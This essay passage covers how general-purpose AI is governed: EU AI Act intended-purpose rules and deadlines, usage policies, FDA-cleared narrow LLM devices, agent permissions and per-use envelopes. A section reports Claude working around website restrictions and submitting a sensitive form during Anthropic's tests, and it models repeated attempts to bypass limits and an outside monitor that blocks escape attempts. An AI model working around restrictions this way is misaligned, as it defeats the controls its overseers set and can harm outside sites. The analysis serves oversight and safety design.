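The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose a way to determine the intended purpose of a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot sold to the public. Under the draft, if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

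This reads the provider's omissions permissively, but here that adds to the provider's duties rather than its freedom, which gives it a reason to be specific. The guidelines are not binding, and the May 2026 version is a draft.

If the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, its duties can move to the customer. Suppose an employer uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, although the provider has ruled out recruitment. Under Article 25 of the Act, the employer has changed the system's intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties, even though it did not train the model and probably cannot inspect it.

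DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, goes further and argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool always defines its intended purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's materials. In the employer's case, though, the same party has the duties under both readings.

Most of these rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) postponed the high-risk rules, and the amended *Article 113* gives the new dates.

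| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| February 2025 | The first eight bans, including social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, including fines for those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; transparency duties for older systems that generate content |
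| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, including Article 25 |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

So in December 2026 the employer can rank applicants with a chatbot without taking on a provider's duties under the Act. Some systems may stay outside the rules for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules for listed uses will cover a system already on the market in December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, and that systems used by public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline.

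Europe's standards bodies contributed to the delay by twice missing the deadline for the technical standards. The European Parliament's briefing records only one finished standard by October 2026, and it covers how a company manages quality. The standards that would help a provider show that a high-risk system works are still in development.

The EU already has some power over the companies that make general models. The amendment put the Commission's AI Office in charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including the best-known chatbots. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

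### Usage policies

A usage policy is a developer's list of what customers may not do with its system. Like a permissive operational design domain, it allows even tasks nobody has tested. Most forbidden uses are harmful or legally sensitive, so the limits do not mark where the model stops being reliable. For example, no policy would forbid asking a model to translate a rare dialect, even though it might do so poorly.

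Policies are also hard to enforce because the purpose of a request is often missing from its text. An employer and a careers adviser could paste in the same job applications and ask which is strongest. Only the employer is selecting staff, but software that scans the messages cannot distinguish the two uses.

### Narrow products built on general models

A company can also build a product with one stated use on top of a general model and gather evidence for that use alone. The clearest example so far is UpDoc, which helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). Its maker calls it the first cleared medical software in which patients talk to a language model.

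The language model can phrase a question in countless ways, but it has very little authority because it does not choose the dose. IntuitionLabs' *FDA clears first LLM as a medical device* describes a device with two separate parts. One converses with the patient and records blood sugar, meals, symptoms and whether the patient has followed the treatment. The other carries out a physician's dosing instructions.

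This design makes the part with authority small enough to test in the ordinary way. The model can still cause harm if it passes that part a wrong number. Suppose a patient reports a reading of 108 and the model records 180. The dosing rule might then raise the insulin when it should not, even though the rule worked as the physician intended. At one such error per 1,000 readings, a patient who reports once a day would have one about every three years, but a service with 10,000 such patients would have ten a day. Repeating the number back to the patient before using it would catch many of these errors.

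Other generative products have not reached this stage. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that in March 2026 FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray, which drafts a radiology report from an image. The designation is not permission to sell. Limbic's Unpacked is on sale in the US without FDA authorisation, under a pilot programme. Innolitics explains that the pilot postpones some of the evidence until after launch, and that Limbic will use data from real patients to apply for authorisation. This partly reverses the usual order, in which validation comes before permission.

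The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. Covington's *FDA releases highly anticipated discussion paper* (2026) explains that risk under the FDA's framework depends on how strongly a device directs its user towards an action, or whether it takes the action itself, and on how serious a mistake would be. The framework therefore takes account of the device's authority, unlike the EU's high-risk category.

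The paper also suggests a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how physicians train. According to Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach*, a device would first be tested on benchmarks and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. This is attractive because it avoids having to test every possible input, just as nobody tests a new doctor on every possible patient. But examiners can generalise from a doctor's answers because they have long experience of what people who pass such exams can do. They have much less experience of this kind with language models, which may fail easy questions even when they can answer hard ones.

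A narrow product also depends on a model that another company may change. If the supplier updates the model, the device maker's evidence applies to a version no longer in use. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* notes that FDA asks how to handle such updates. The options for monitoring include repeating the original benchmarks and having independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations. The comment period ended in October, and FDA has not turned these ideas into rules.

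### Limits on what an agent may do

Developers often limit what an agent can do instead of the conditions it can operate in. An agent might be able to read a company's email and draft replies but not send them. In PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity company, expects control of AI systems to depend increasingly on "what authorities they possess" and "which actions require approval".

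Permissions are much easier to enforce than a usage policy. Software can block a forbidden action whatever text led to it, so nobody has to interpret the user's purpose. But a permission limits a different thing from an operational design domain. If x is the situation, f(x) the action the system takes, D the tested conditions and A the permitted actions:

- An operational design domain requires that x is in D.
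- A permission requires that f(x) is in A.

An agent can satisfy the second requirement every time and still choose the wrong permitted action. Suppose a company lets an agent pay up to 50 invoices a day, with a limit of £200 each. The agent can lose at most £10,000 a day. If it wrongly pays one invoice in 100, the expected loss is at most £100 a day. If a supplier then changes its invoice layout and the agent starts to get one in four wrong, the expected loss rises to as much as £2,500 a day, although every payment is still within the agent's permissions.

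The £10,000 cap is still useful because it holds even when the company knows nothing about the agent's reliability. It works best for harms that are easy to count and reverse, and less well for an agent that advises on medicines, because a single permitted sentence could do serious harm.

### When the system works around the limit

Permissions also work only if the system does not bypass them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and the company's own use. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In others, it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have.

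Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified the agencies. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Access will stay off until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

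Waymo's cars also crossed a limit when they entered closed lanes, but a car that finds a road blocked does not try one unauthorized route after another. An agent built to solve problems may treat a restriction as another problem and keep looking for ways around it.

This changes how much protection a mostly sound barrier gives. Suppose each possible way around a restriction has a 1% chance of working. A system that runs into the barrier once, by accident, gets through 1% of the time. If an agent tries 50 different ways and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is:

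1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Testing the system against the limit only once would therefore greatly understate the risk. Engineers have to test the limit against something that is trying to get past it, which is normal in computer security but not when testing whether an automated shuttle stops for rain.

A Level 4 car enforces its own limits, but an agent that may work around its limits should be checked from outside. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such check for its testing environments. A separate program looks for attempts to escape, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is similar to how a car responds to leaving its domain, except that the program monitors the agent's behaviour rather than external conditions such as weather.

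Training the agent to respect limits would also help, but it is not yet reliable enough to replace outside checks. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic has said that its training of this kind is still insufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer.

Disconnecting the tests from the live web protects outside websites, but the results are then evidence only about the closed environment. An agent that behaves well on copies of websites may meet quite different restrictions on the live web, where its customers will want to use it.

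### One use at a time

Some people would say it is a mistake to ask for a general-purpose model's envelope, because an envelope could belong to each use of the model instead. Nobody asks for the operational design domain of an engine, because the limits belong to the lorry or boat that contains it. The EU's separation of models from systems fits this view. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the supply chain into companies that provide a model, fine-tune it, build it into a product and put the product to use, and examines the documents they pass to one another.

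Suppose a bank uses a general model to answer customers' questions about card fees. It could write:

Envelope = (question is about card fees) ∧ (question is in English) ∧ (answer is in the approved leaflet) ∧ (refund ≤ £20)

The last condition is a permission that ordinary software can enforce. The others need a second program to classify the question and check the answer, and that program will make some mistakes. The bank can still test the whole arrangement. If 3,000 typical questions produce no wrong answers, the error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The bank can send anything outside the envelope to a member of staff.

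The main drawback is the amount of work. A bank that uses the model for 200 tasks and tests each one that thoroughly needs 600,000 test questions, and it must repeat some of them whenever the model changes. Companies buy general models largely to avoid building and testing a separate system for each task.

The opposing view is that the concept of an envelope does not fit general-purpose AI at all. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, finds that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems is harder to identify, and that a system can move into a higher risk category when someone applies it to a new area. A chatbot's user chooses the task after the sale and may change it every few minutes, with no one there to write an envelope for each task.

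Agents are a harder case, because even a narrow task does not fix the conditions they operate in. The agents in Anthropic's report were mostly looking things up online, but some submitted forms or got around access restrictions. A driverless taxi chooses its own route, but only among roads its operator has mapped. An agent on the open web chooses which sites to visit and what to do there, so it partly creates the conditions its developers would have had to test.

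The first view is right about products like the bank's assistant or UpDoc, where someone has fixed the task and a separate program controls the important actions. It does not yet work for an agent with free use of the web. A company could give such an agent an envelope by allowing it to visit only ten listed websites and testing it on each, but this restriction would remove much of what made the agent worth buying.
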